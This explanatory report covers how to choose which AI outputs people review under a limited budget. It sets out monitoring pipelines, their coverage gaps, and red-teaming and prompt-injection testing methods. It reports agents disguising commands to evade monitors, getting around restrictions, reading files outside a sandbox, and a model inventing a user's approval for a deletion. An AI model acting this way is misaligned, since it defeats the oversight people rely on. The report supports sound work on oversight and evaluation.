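# Which AI Outputs Should Humans Check? Experimental Design for a Limited Review Budget

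## The review budget problem

The review budget problem is how to choose which outputs of an AI system people should check when they have time to check only a few. The outputs may be chat answers, pieces of code, or transcripts, which are records of everything an AI agent wrote and did while working on a task. The pool is the full set of outputs to choose from. A review is one person's check of one output, and it ends in a verdict. The review budget is the number of reviews, or hours of reviewing, available in a period. A failure is an output that a correct and fully informed reviewer would judge unacceptable. Actual reviewers can make mistakes or lack information, so their verdicts can be wrong.

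The pool of outputs to review can be enormous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An automated sweep flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. Individual transcripts have also grown. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. It generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 89% of them in work it delegated to sub-agents.

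Reviewing is slow by comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) describes a study at the software company Sprinklr in which people scored customer-service conversations with voice agents. Each case took roughly 24 to 36 minutes, so a reviewer could score 10 to 15 in a six-hour working day. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate of 6 to 8 minutes for a five-minute session. Even at 6 minutes each, Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take 920,000 hours to review.

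Developers therefore use a monitor to screen outputs before people review them. A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads outputs and gives each a suspicion score, an estimate of how likely or how serious a failure is. This can drastically shrink the pool for human review. Anthropic once found that 133 million contractor chats had run without its filters against biological weapons, and it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A small team can read all 1,197 in full, but that gives it no direct evidence about the transcripts the model didn't flag.

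### A day's pool of 10,000 outputs

Suppose an overseer, the person or team in charge of reviewing, receives 10,000 outputs in a day and can review only 200 of them. A monitor has sorted the outputs into three groups by suspicion score.

| Group | Outputs | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Middle | 1,900 | 2% | 38 |
| Low | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 0.76% | 76 |

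The overseer knows which group each output is in but does not know the true rates shown in the table, and has only estimates from earlier reviews or the monitor's scores. The 200 reviews cover 2% of the pool and would take 80 to 120 hours at the pace Singh and colleagues observed. A review in the high group is the most likely to find a failure, but 46 of the 76 failures are outside that group.

### Measuring, catching and learning

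How the overseer should use the 200 reviews depends on their purpose. The overseer can use them to estimate how often the model fails, for instance to compare it with an earlier model, or to catch failures before they do harm, by blocking or correcting the outputs. Developers can also use the verdicts to improve the model or its monitor.

Catching failures and estimating the failure rate call for different choices of what to review. Suppose the overseer reviews all 100 outputs in the high group and a random 100 from the middle group. On average, this catches 32 failures, whereas a random 200 outputs from the whole pool would contain 1.5. But if the overseer reported 32 failures in 200 reviews as a model failure rate of 16%, the estimate would be about 21 times too high. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn of a related distortion in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. When models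 report confidence in their own answers, checking mostly low-confidence answers can under-represent the errors that a model makes with high confidence.

Neither choice is obviously right for learning. The monitor's scores were least accurate for the eight failures in the low group. Finding one of them may improve the next version of the monitor more than finding ten failures of a kind it already detects, but only one in 1,000 outputs in that group is a failure.

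Tax authorities face the same conflict. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit that the United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs. The IRS's research programme randomly selects about 15,000 returns a year within classes of taxpayers and examines them almost line by line. Its operational audits are narrower and concentrate on returns with a high risk score to collect money. The IRS uses the random audits, but not the operational ones, to train the risk score and to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay. Critics object that the random audits burden people who paid what they owed.

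A single review can serve two purposes in AI oversight too. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how a firm should spread human labels over many tasks for which it also has cheap AI predictions. In their method, each label improves the estimate for its task and also shows how far off the AI's predictions are there, which guides the choice of the next label. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, separate two of the purposes, labelling to improve a model and inspecting to keep wrong answers from users. Practical advice tends to mix purposes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a 2026 guide to reading transcripts, suggests sampling transcripts of different lengths, which helps give a general picture. It also suggests looking at runs that hit a token limit and at successes with suspiciously few steps,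 which is closer to looking for faults.

### Beliefs, scores and bits

A prior is the probability that the overseer gives to a statement before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give to it afterwards. Suppose the overseer knows only the overall failure rate, so the prior probability that a given output is a failure is 76 in 10,000. The monitor then places the output in the high group. That group contains 30 of the 76 failures (39%) and 70 of the 9,924 acceptable outputs (0.7%), so a high score is about 56 times as common among failures as among acceptable outputs. Under Bayes' rule, the overseer multiplies the prior odds by this factor. The odds of failure rise from 76 to 9,924 to 30 to 70, which gives a posterior probability of 30%.

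The same monitor can look good or poor depending on how common failures are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of those in real use and calculates that only 44% of flagged queries would be malicious. A monitor that flags 90% of malicious queries and 10% of harmless ones would give that figure. In a pool where only 0.76% of outputs are failures, about 6% of the outputs flagged by a monitor with those error rates would be failures.

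Beliefs about a rate change in the same way. Suppose the overseer's prior estimate of the middle group's failure rate is 2%, with the same weight as 50 earlier reviews that found one failure. If 100 new reviews find five failures, the posterior estimate is 6 in 150, or 4%. If the prior instead had the weight of 5,000 reviews that found 100 failures, the same evidence would raise the estimate only to 105 in 5,100, or about 2.1%.

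A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example that 30% of all cases with a score of 0.3 should turn out positive. Calibration is separate from ranking. If the monitor scored every output in the high group at 0.9, that group would still come first in the queue, but the overseer would expect 90 failures there and find 30.

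Researchers often summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort cases into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. This number can mislead when failures are rare. Scoring the high group at 60% when its true rate is 30% adds only 0.3 percentage points to the error, because the group is 1% of the pool. If the monitor instead scored the low group at 0.1% when its true rate was 0.5%, that would add about as much to the error, but it would hide 32 failures among outputs that hardly anyone reads.

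Models vary in how well calibrated they are. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of its day were poorly calibrated, unlike older ones, while the 2021 work found some newer families both accurate and well calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) used 12 benchmarks to test nine models that filter unsafe content. It found that they tended to be overconfident and were significantly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Current general-purpose models still estimate the accuracy of their own answers poorly. On a benchmark of questions with images, Choi and colleagues found all eight models overconfident on average, with gaps between confidence and accuracy of up to 60 percentage points. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy,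 though, so the scores were still useful for sorting answers into groups.

Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. In the example, the verdict on one output has an entropy of 0.88 bits in the high group, 0.14 in the middle group and 0.011 in the low group. Entropy peaks at a 50% chance of failure and falls on both sides, so an output with a 95% chance of failure has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, although it is more suspicious than one at 50%. A group's total entropy also depends on its size. If the outputs fail independently at the rates in the table, the entropies add up to 88 bits in the high group, 269 in the middle and 91 in the low, so most of the uncertainty about the day's verdicts is in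 the middle group.

### Ignorance and disagreement

Two questions can have the same entropy even though further reviews would reduce it much more for one than for the other. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on each answer in both cases. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but no available information would let them predict the flip. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability that would remain even with full knowledge.

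A reviewer's verdict can be uncertain because reviewers disagree or because the overseer doesn't know enough about the output. Suppose the overseer knows that half of all qualified reviewers would reject output A, a tasteless joke. Output B is a piece of code that either works or doesn't, and every reviewer who ran it would agree. If the overseer also gives B a 50% chance of rejection, each verdict has 1 bit of entropy. One review of B removes the whole bit, but a review of A leaves the next reviewer's verdict as uncertain as before. Many cases lie in between. Suppose it is equally likely that 10% or 90% of reviewers would reject output C. The entropy is again 1 bit, but 0.47 bits would remain even if the overseer knew which percentage was right. Reviews can remove the other 0.53 bits, which come from the overseer's ignorance.

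*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) applies this decomposition to AI judges, models that stand in for human graders. To test it against known values, Lail had a judge predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions, with each actual roll serving as an expert's label. As more rolls came in, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

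How much human experts disagree depends on the subject. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts with a shared rubric. Agreement was poor, between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and it was worst on suicide and self-harm. Based on interviews, the researchers attributed the differences to the psychiatrists' clinical philosophies. Three raters are few, but if that explanation is right, a larger panel would measure the disagreement more precisely without reducing it. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people rating how harmful AI outputs were agreed much more, at about 0.80 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where experts differ on principle, someone has to decide which standard counts, and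 the example's figure of 76 failures assumes that this decision has been made.

Reviews from the wrong part of the pool can also leave uncertainty unchanged, however many there are. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A hidden coin fixes the labels in one region, and the labels everywhere else are random and unrelated to it. Sampling outside the region never reduces the 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, while a single observation inside removes it. Similarly, an overseer who reviews only the high group can't learn about any kind of failure that the monitor always scores low. Young also shows that *n* observations provide almost no information unless a share of at least about 1/*n* falls in the informative region, which is half a percent for 200 reviews.

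Some researchers doubt that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is the right approach. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the terms now cover too many different ideas, and that the decision at stake should determine how uncertainty is measured.

### Five ways to choose

The most direct rule is to review the outputs with the highest suspicion scores. Random sampling gives each output a known probability of review. Bayesian experimental design selects the outputs whose verdicts should most reduce uncertainty about a stated unknown, such as the failure rate of the low-suspicion group. A value-of-information rule selects the reviews that should most improve a decision, such as whether to withdraw a model. In the theory of audit games, an inspector with few inspections should choose them unpredictably, so that a party that may break the rules cannot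 tell where it is safe to misbehave.

These rules serve different purposes. Reviewing the highest scores suits catching failures, random sampling suits measurement, and experimental design suits learning. Value of information can serve any of these aims if someone can state the decision and how bad a mistake would be. Audit games are meant to prevent failures through deterrence. They also allow for a model whose behaviour depends on its prediction of what people will review. The other four rules, in their basic form, assume the day's 10,000 outputs would be the same whichever rule the overseer adopts.

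## Reviewing the most suspicious cases, as developers do now

Under top-score review, people read the outputs with the highest suspicion scores first and stop when the review budget runs out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described using versions of this rule to watch their own AI agents. Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers create situations that may make a model fail instead of waiting for failures in ordinary use.

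### Why the top of the list catches the most

Suppose every review takes the same time, every failure does the same harm, and reviewers recognise any failure they read. The expected number of failures caught is then the sum of the failure probabilities of the outputs on the review list. Replacing an output on the list with one more likely to fail raises this sum. Reviewing the outputs with the highest failure probabilities therefore catches the most failures on average of any rule based on the same scores.

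In the running example, the 200 most suspicious outputs contain about 32 failures, or 42% of the day's total, compared with 1.5 in a random 200. Catching as many by random sampling would take about 4,200 reviews, or roughly 1,700 to 2,500 hours instead of 80 to 120.

If some failures do more harm than others, the overseer should multiply the probability of each failure by the harm it would do. An output with a 30% chance of a minor fault that does 1 unit of harm has an expected harm of 0.3. A command with a 1% chance of deleting a database, which would do 100 units of harm, has an expected harm of 1, so the overseer should check it first even though it is probably fine. The order reverses if the command takes five times as long to check, because reviewing it then addresses only 0.2 units of expected harm in the time the other review addresses 0.3.

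Further reviews quickly become less useful. In the example, the first 100 reviews catch 30 failures and the next 100 catch two. Reviewing the rest of the middle group would take another 1,800 reviews, or nine more days' budget, and catch 36 more failures. Among outputs less suspicious than these, it takes 1,000 reviews to find one failure.

### From monitor to escalation

Developers put several stages between an agent's output and a human reviewer. The system first records what the agent did and passes the record to a monitor, which either flags it or assigns a severity level. A filter, usually another model, then discards common kinds of false alarm, and a further model may summarise what is left. A person reads the remaining cases and decides whether to escalate any of them to people who can investigate, repair a safeguard or change how the company trains the model.

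A filter saves reviewers' time, but it can also reduce the number of failures they catch. Suppose a filter discards 60 false alarms and three failures from the 100 outputs in the high group. The overseer can use the 63 freed reviews on the middle group, where they catch 1.3 failures on average. The number of failures caught that day falls from 32 to about 30. The filter would help only if the outputs it discarded failed less often than the outputs reviewed instead, but 4.8% of the discarded outputs are failures, compared with 2% of the middle group.

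Most of this monitoring happens offline, after the agent has acted, so reviewers can limit the damage or prevent a repeat but can't stop the original action. Other safeguards block actions before they happen, which requires an automatic decision within seconds. A company may use both, so a monitor may report an attempt that another safeguard has already blocked.

The companies say less about escalation than about detection. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it was more likely to assign a team to major problems, such as models gaming their training tasks, than to rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misbehaving models. It expected the investigations to catch blatant cases but thought they might miss subtler ones that left no conclusive evidence.

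### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The monitor had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI also ran other monitors, some of them older models, over each trajectory (the full sequence of an agent's steps on a task). More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

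Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the system examined tens of millions of trajectories in about five months. It sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, and fewer than one for every 10,000 trajectories.

At that volume a small team can read every alert, so at this stage the monitor's threshold limits what people see far more than the review budget does. If OpenAI lowered the threshold until ten times as many trajectories qualified, reviewers would have about 70 alerts a day, and the extra cases would show whether failures had been scoring below the old threshold.

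The alerts revealed real misbehaviour. Agents had disguised commands to evade monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to complete a task, but it had seen no sabotage and no signs of goals beyond the task. The absence of top-level alerts fits that conclusion, but it could also mean that the monitor missed the worst cases.

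### Anthropic's internal agents

Anthropic's pipeline in February 2026 used more filtering. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the coding agent Claude Code made for more than 90% of employees. Anthropic estimated that the true coverage was higher, because each run examined the whole trajectory up to that point. The monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A smaller model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one transcript for every 500 flags.

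Anthropic tested the monitor on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts researchers construct to contain the kind of harm a misbehaving model might do. The monitor caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks and all 37 in a set of simple ones. It also caught 98% of 46 attacks that outside researchers supplied, and all five in a set made by editing real transcripts. The last set was probably the most realistic, but it was by far the smallest, and a monitor that caught only 55% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in 20.

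The company published its second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, states that coverage by then varied greatly with the type of traffic. In the table, a completion is a single model response, and extended thinking is reasoning the model writes before responding.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
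| Extended-thinking completions from common agent software | Completion only | All |
| Extended-thinking completions with signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filtered out false positives and sent about 50 trajectories a week to researchers. The budget for full human reading had more than doubled since February, but it was still tiny compared with the traffic.

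These percentages describe how much the monitor reads, and people see only a small part of what it flags. Low coverage hurts the detection of single acts most. If Anthropic sampled whole transcripts at 0.2% and every later stage worked perfectly, it would have a 4% chance of catching at least one of 20 separate attempts at the same misconduct. At 25% coverage, the chance would be 99.7%.

The gaps had practical consequences. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to the same commentary, those incidents all occurred in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the sub-agents that the agent started. One sub-agent deleted many jobs,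 and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company also paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Some will stay paused until people have reviewed them by hand. Anthropic chose these environments for review by type of activity, without needing a suspicion score to flag individual cases first.

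### What outsiders can conclude from the published figures

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, concludes in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that the companies don't publish enough for outsiders to judge how effective the monitoring is overall. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about their offline monitoring.

It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitor flagged synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks got past the filters to a human reviewer. Anthropic's February report states that the tests covered the monitor but not the filter. A test of how Anthropic monitors training was similarly limited. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), red-teaming covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

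The untested stages can matter more than the tested one. Suppose a monitor reads 10% of transcripts and flags 91% of the attacks among them. The filter keeps 80% of those, people read half of what remains, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they read. The chance of catching a given attack is the product of these figures, or about 3.3%. If the developer improved the monitor until it flagged every attack it read, the chance would rise only to 3.6%. If people instead read everything that passed the filter, the chance would double to 6.6%. Outsiders who know only the monitor's coverage and its 91% detection rate can't tell which improvement is worth making.

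OpenAI said that its monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The comparison also depends on how many cases employees reported. A monitor that catches a few obvious cases may still miss most of the subtle ones.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four measurements:

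- the share of outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that companies make the synthetic attacks resemble those that real models might attempt, because otherwise the second and third measurements mean little. Anthropic's August figures provide the first measurement. Realism is the hardest recommendation to satisfy, since nobody has a large collection of real sabotage attempts by AI models to copy. Outside testers can partly make up for this by attacking the pipeline in ways its designers did not think of. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks doing so at Anthropic in February and March 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the tester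 found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

None of these recommendations would measure how many failures the monitor misses in real use. Synthetic attacks test a monitor only on attacks that someone thought to write.

### Outputs that nobody flagged

In the accounts of monitoring described here, no developer, evaluator or government institute reports that people also review a random sample of unflagged outputs. Some practices come close. Anthropic mentions "human audits of a small subset" of Claude Code use, but does not say how it chooses the subset. Its employees also report strange behaviour they notice in their own work. Those reports can reveal failures that a monitor misses, but they are more likely to cover failures that are easy to see.

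Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes expert review of hundreds of transcripts "sampled by a variety of means". The transcripts were part of a broad assessment that included test scenarios and training data. The description does not give each transcript's probability of selection, or inclusion probability, which an overseer needs to estimate a failure rate without bias.

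Without a check on unflagged outputs, companies tend to learn of missed failures by accident or from outsiders. For example, Anthropic's first search for models that had reached the open internet missed a set of transcripts from models that had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, scanning them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and having Claude review the transcripts with those signs. This second search found all four known incidents, so it would have caught the one the first search missed.

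A fault in the monitoring can also look like an absence of failures. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for its contractors also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, and nothing from that traffic reached reviewers for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from its own teams, according to The Next Web. Only 62 did not come from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

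In the running example, the overseer could check the low group by moving 20 of the 200 reviews there from the middle group. This would reduce the expected catch only slightly, from 32 failures to 31.6. At the low group's true failure rate of 0.1%, the 20 reviews would have only a 2% chance of finding a failure. But if the monitor had a serious blind spot and 10% of the low group were failures, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

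### How red teams choose their cases

Red-teamers decide which situations to put a model in, so they choose cases before any output exists. The simplest method is to assign people to topics. Anthropic divides many of its tests this way, with separate sets for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and election integrity. It also hires workers through data companies for adversarial testing, and uses attacks written by professional red-teamers to test agents that browse the web. A specialist can recognise a dangerous answer that a general classifier would miss. But the method covers only the assigned topics, and skilled testers are expensive.

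Automated generation lets developers test many more cases. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was offensive. About 3.7% of the questions, or some 18,500, drew an offensive reply. The researchers had not told the question-writing model which topics to attack.

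The researchers then used the results to guide the search. In one method, they showed the question-writing model some of its earlier questions, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and asked for more. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to write questions that drew such replies. This raised the success rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word, so the search was mostly finding the same weakness again. Ten different failures may be more useful to someone repairing the chatbot than a thousand versions of one.

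### Bayesian red teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, addressed both the cost of testing and the repetition. Their method suits a tester who can send a limited number of prompts to a model and can see only its replies. It works as follows:

1. The tester starts with a large pool of candidate prompts and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
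2. The tester sends a small first batch to the model, and a classifier scores how bad each reply is.
3. From these scores, the tester fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score an untested prompt would get. The researchers used a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The margin is narrow for prompts similar to those already tested and wide for unfamiliar ones.
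4. The tester ranks the untested prompts by how much they might improve on the results so far, with a penalty for resembling failures already found.
5. The tester sends the best prompts to the model, adds the new scores to the data and fits the surrogate again. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

The usual measure of potential in the fourth step is expected improvement. Let *b* be the best score so far, and suppose the surrogate predicts a score of *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*. The expected improvement is

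EI = (*μ* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*) / *σ*.

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of its bell curve at *z*. The formula averages the amount by which the new score might exceed *b*, counting any score below *b* as zero.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.7. Prompt A resembles many tested prompts, and the surrogate predicts a score of 0.6 for it, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Prompt B is unfamiliar, and the surrogate predicts 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Top-score selection would test A because its predicted score is higher. Bayesian red teaming would test B because its expected improvement is about 0.045, compared with about 0.0004 for A. B has about a 25% chance of beating 0.7, while A will almost certainly score below it.

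The penalty for resemblance addresses the repetition that Perez and colleagues saw by comparing the word sequences in a candidate prompt with those in the failures already found. The method increases the weight of the penalty if those failures become too uniform and lowers it if they are more diverse than required. A variant also edits the prompts in the pool, so the search can go beyond their original wording. In experiments on chatbots, text generators and image generators, Lee and colleagues found more failures with their approach than with the methods they compared it to, at the same number of queries and with the required diversity.

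If the classifier can't detect a kind of harm, its scores won't steer the search towards it. The surrogate also assumes that similar prompts produce similar scores, so the search can miss an isolated failure among harmless cases. The method took little effort to run because a classifier judged the replies. If a person had to judge each one, the tester could run far fewer rounds, and choosing prompts well would matter more.

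### Red-teaming in 2026

Red-teaming now often tests whole sequences of actions, whereas the earlier work scored single replies. For the automated audit in its September 2026 system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions with each model it compared. In each session, an investigator model sets up one of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand, and tries to draw out revealing behaviour. It can play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

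This process combines the three ways of choosing cases. People write most of the scenarios, and the investigator generates the details and adapts to the model's responses. Some scenarios also continue real sessions in which a model behaved recklessly. Anthropic uses these sparingly, because too many could fit the audit too closely to one situation, and a transcript that one model produced may be unnatural for another. Anthropic doesn't describe a surrogate model that decides which scenario to run next. Using the same list of scenarios for every model suits Anthropic's purpose, because it uses the scores mainly to compare models. If a Bayesian search chose different cases for each model, a difference in scores might come from the cases.

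Anthropic acknowledges that its tests have limited coverage of very long tasks, several models working together, and languages other than English. Tests can also become outdated as models improve. During the training of Mythos 5.1, people reading transcripts noticed that some computer-use environments rewarded destructive actions. A full audit found that about half of the environments encouraged cheating or left an opening for it. Those environments had passed earlier checks partly because Anthropic ran them with older models, which weren't capable enough to find the openings.

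Human reading revealed a kind of fault that the automatic checks had missed. Anthropic could then build a targeted test and search every environment for it. Similarly, an outside evaluator saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), then searched its earlier records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing unnoticed.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

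Reviews of flagged outputs show how many flags are correct, but not how many failures the monitor missed. A developer can use results from synthetic attacks to correct for the misses only if real failures are as easy to detect as synthetic ones. Suppose the overseer reviews the whole high group and finds 30 failures, and the monitor catches 91% of synthetic attacks. Dividing 30 by 0.91 gives an estimate of 33 failures in the pool. The true number is 76, because the monitor puts only 39% of real failures in the high group.

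Anthropic reports that it detected Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, the model needed a user's approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. This figure depends on what the monitor detected, and the monitored traffic included test transcripts as well as ordinary work, so the percentage doesn't measure how often the model circumvents restrictions in everyday use, inside or outside the company.

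Red-team results have the opposite problem, since testers choose situations in which failure is likely. The overall failure rate is the average of the model's failure rates in each kind of situation, weighted by how common each kind is. A red team measures only the failure rates, and only for the situations it chose. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without providing a password, every model it tried guessed at login details in every run. The test result would be the same whether one task in 10,000 begins that way, so that the behaviour affects 0.01% of tasks, or one in 100 does, so that it affects 1%.

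Test conditions can also differ from normal use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, or 8%, a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The institute had given the models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. The result shows that such behaviour is possible and serious, but the 8% rate applies to that challenge under those conditions.

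Even within one test, the rate depends on what the testers count. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. The two successes came in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in 14% of scenarios. Which rate is more relevant depends on whether an attacker gets one try (0.07%) or can keep trying (14%).

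Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates, because every model faces the same cases. But a comparison can still favour one model if the testers used another to choose the cases. In Anthropic's browser test, the attacks were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to newer models. Without extra safeguards, 2.6% of the attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, but attacks developed against that model might have succeeded more often.

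## Random sampling to measure how often a model fails

An overseer can estimate how often a model fails by reviewing outputs chosen at random. In uniform random sampling, every output in the pool has the same inclusion probability, which is 200 in 10,000, or 2%, in the running example. The share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Any one sample may give a figure that is too high or too low, but the average over all possible samples equals the true rate. This holds however bad the monitor is, because its scores don't affect which outputs are chosen.

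The overseer can also reuse the 200 verdicts to estimate things that nobody planned to measure when drawing the sample, such as how common one kind of failure is, or what share of failures the monitor scored low. A sample that favours one kind of output is less useful for questions it wasn't designed for.

### What 200 random reviews can show

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For a uniform sample of *n* reviews and a failure rate *p*, it is

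SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 200 reviews and the example's rate of 0.76%, the standard error is 0.61 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. On about one day in five, the sample would contain no failures. If it contained two, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. (A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should give a range that includes the true value in at least 95% of samples.) Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the failure rate would take about 2,100 reviews.

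The size of the pool hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A random sample of 200 from the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would measure a 0.76% failure rate about as precisely as a random sample of 200 from the day's 10,000 outputs.

A sample without failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in 200 reviews is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is 1.49%. The overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of reviews. The limit is only weak reassurance here, since a rate of 1.5% would mean 150 failures a day.

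Detecting rare failures takes far more reviews. The overseer needs about 30,000 random reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. That is 150 days' budget, or 12,000 to 18,000 hours at the pace Singh and colleagues observed. Even then, the overseer would learn little from a single sighting about how common the failure is.

Overseers can combine the samples from many days. Thirty days of uniform sampling give 6,000 reviews and a standard error of 0.11 points, and 6,000 reviews without a failure would put the rate below about 0.05%. But the combined figure is an average over the month, so it would describe neither version of the model well if the developer replaced the model halfway through.

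### Weighting unequal samples

Uniform sampling puts about 160 of the 200 reviews in the low group, where they find a failure roughly once every six days. The overseer can sample suspicious outputs more heavily and still get an unbiased estimate by weighting each verdict by one over its inclusion probability. Let *N* be the size of the pool and *π*ᵢ the inclusion probability of output *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is

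estimated rate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the reviewed outputs. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two American survey statisticians published in 1952.

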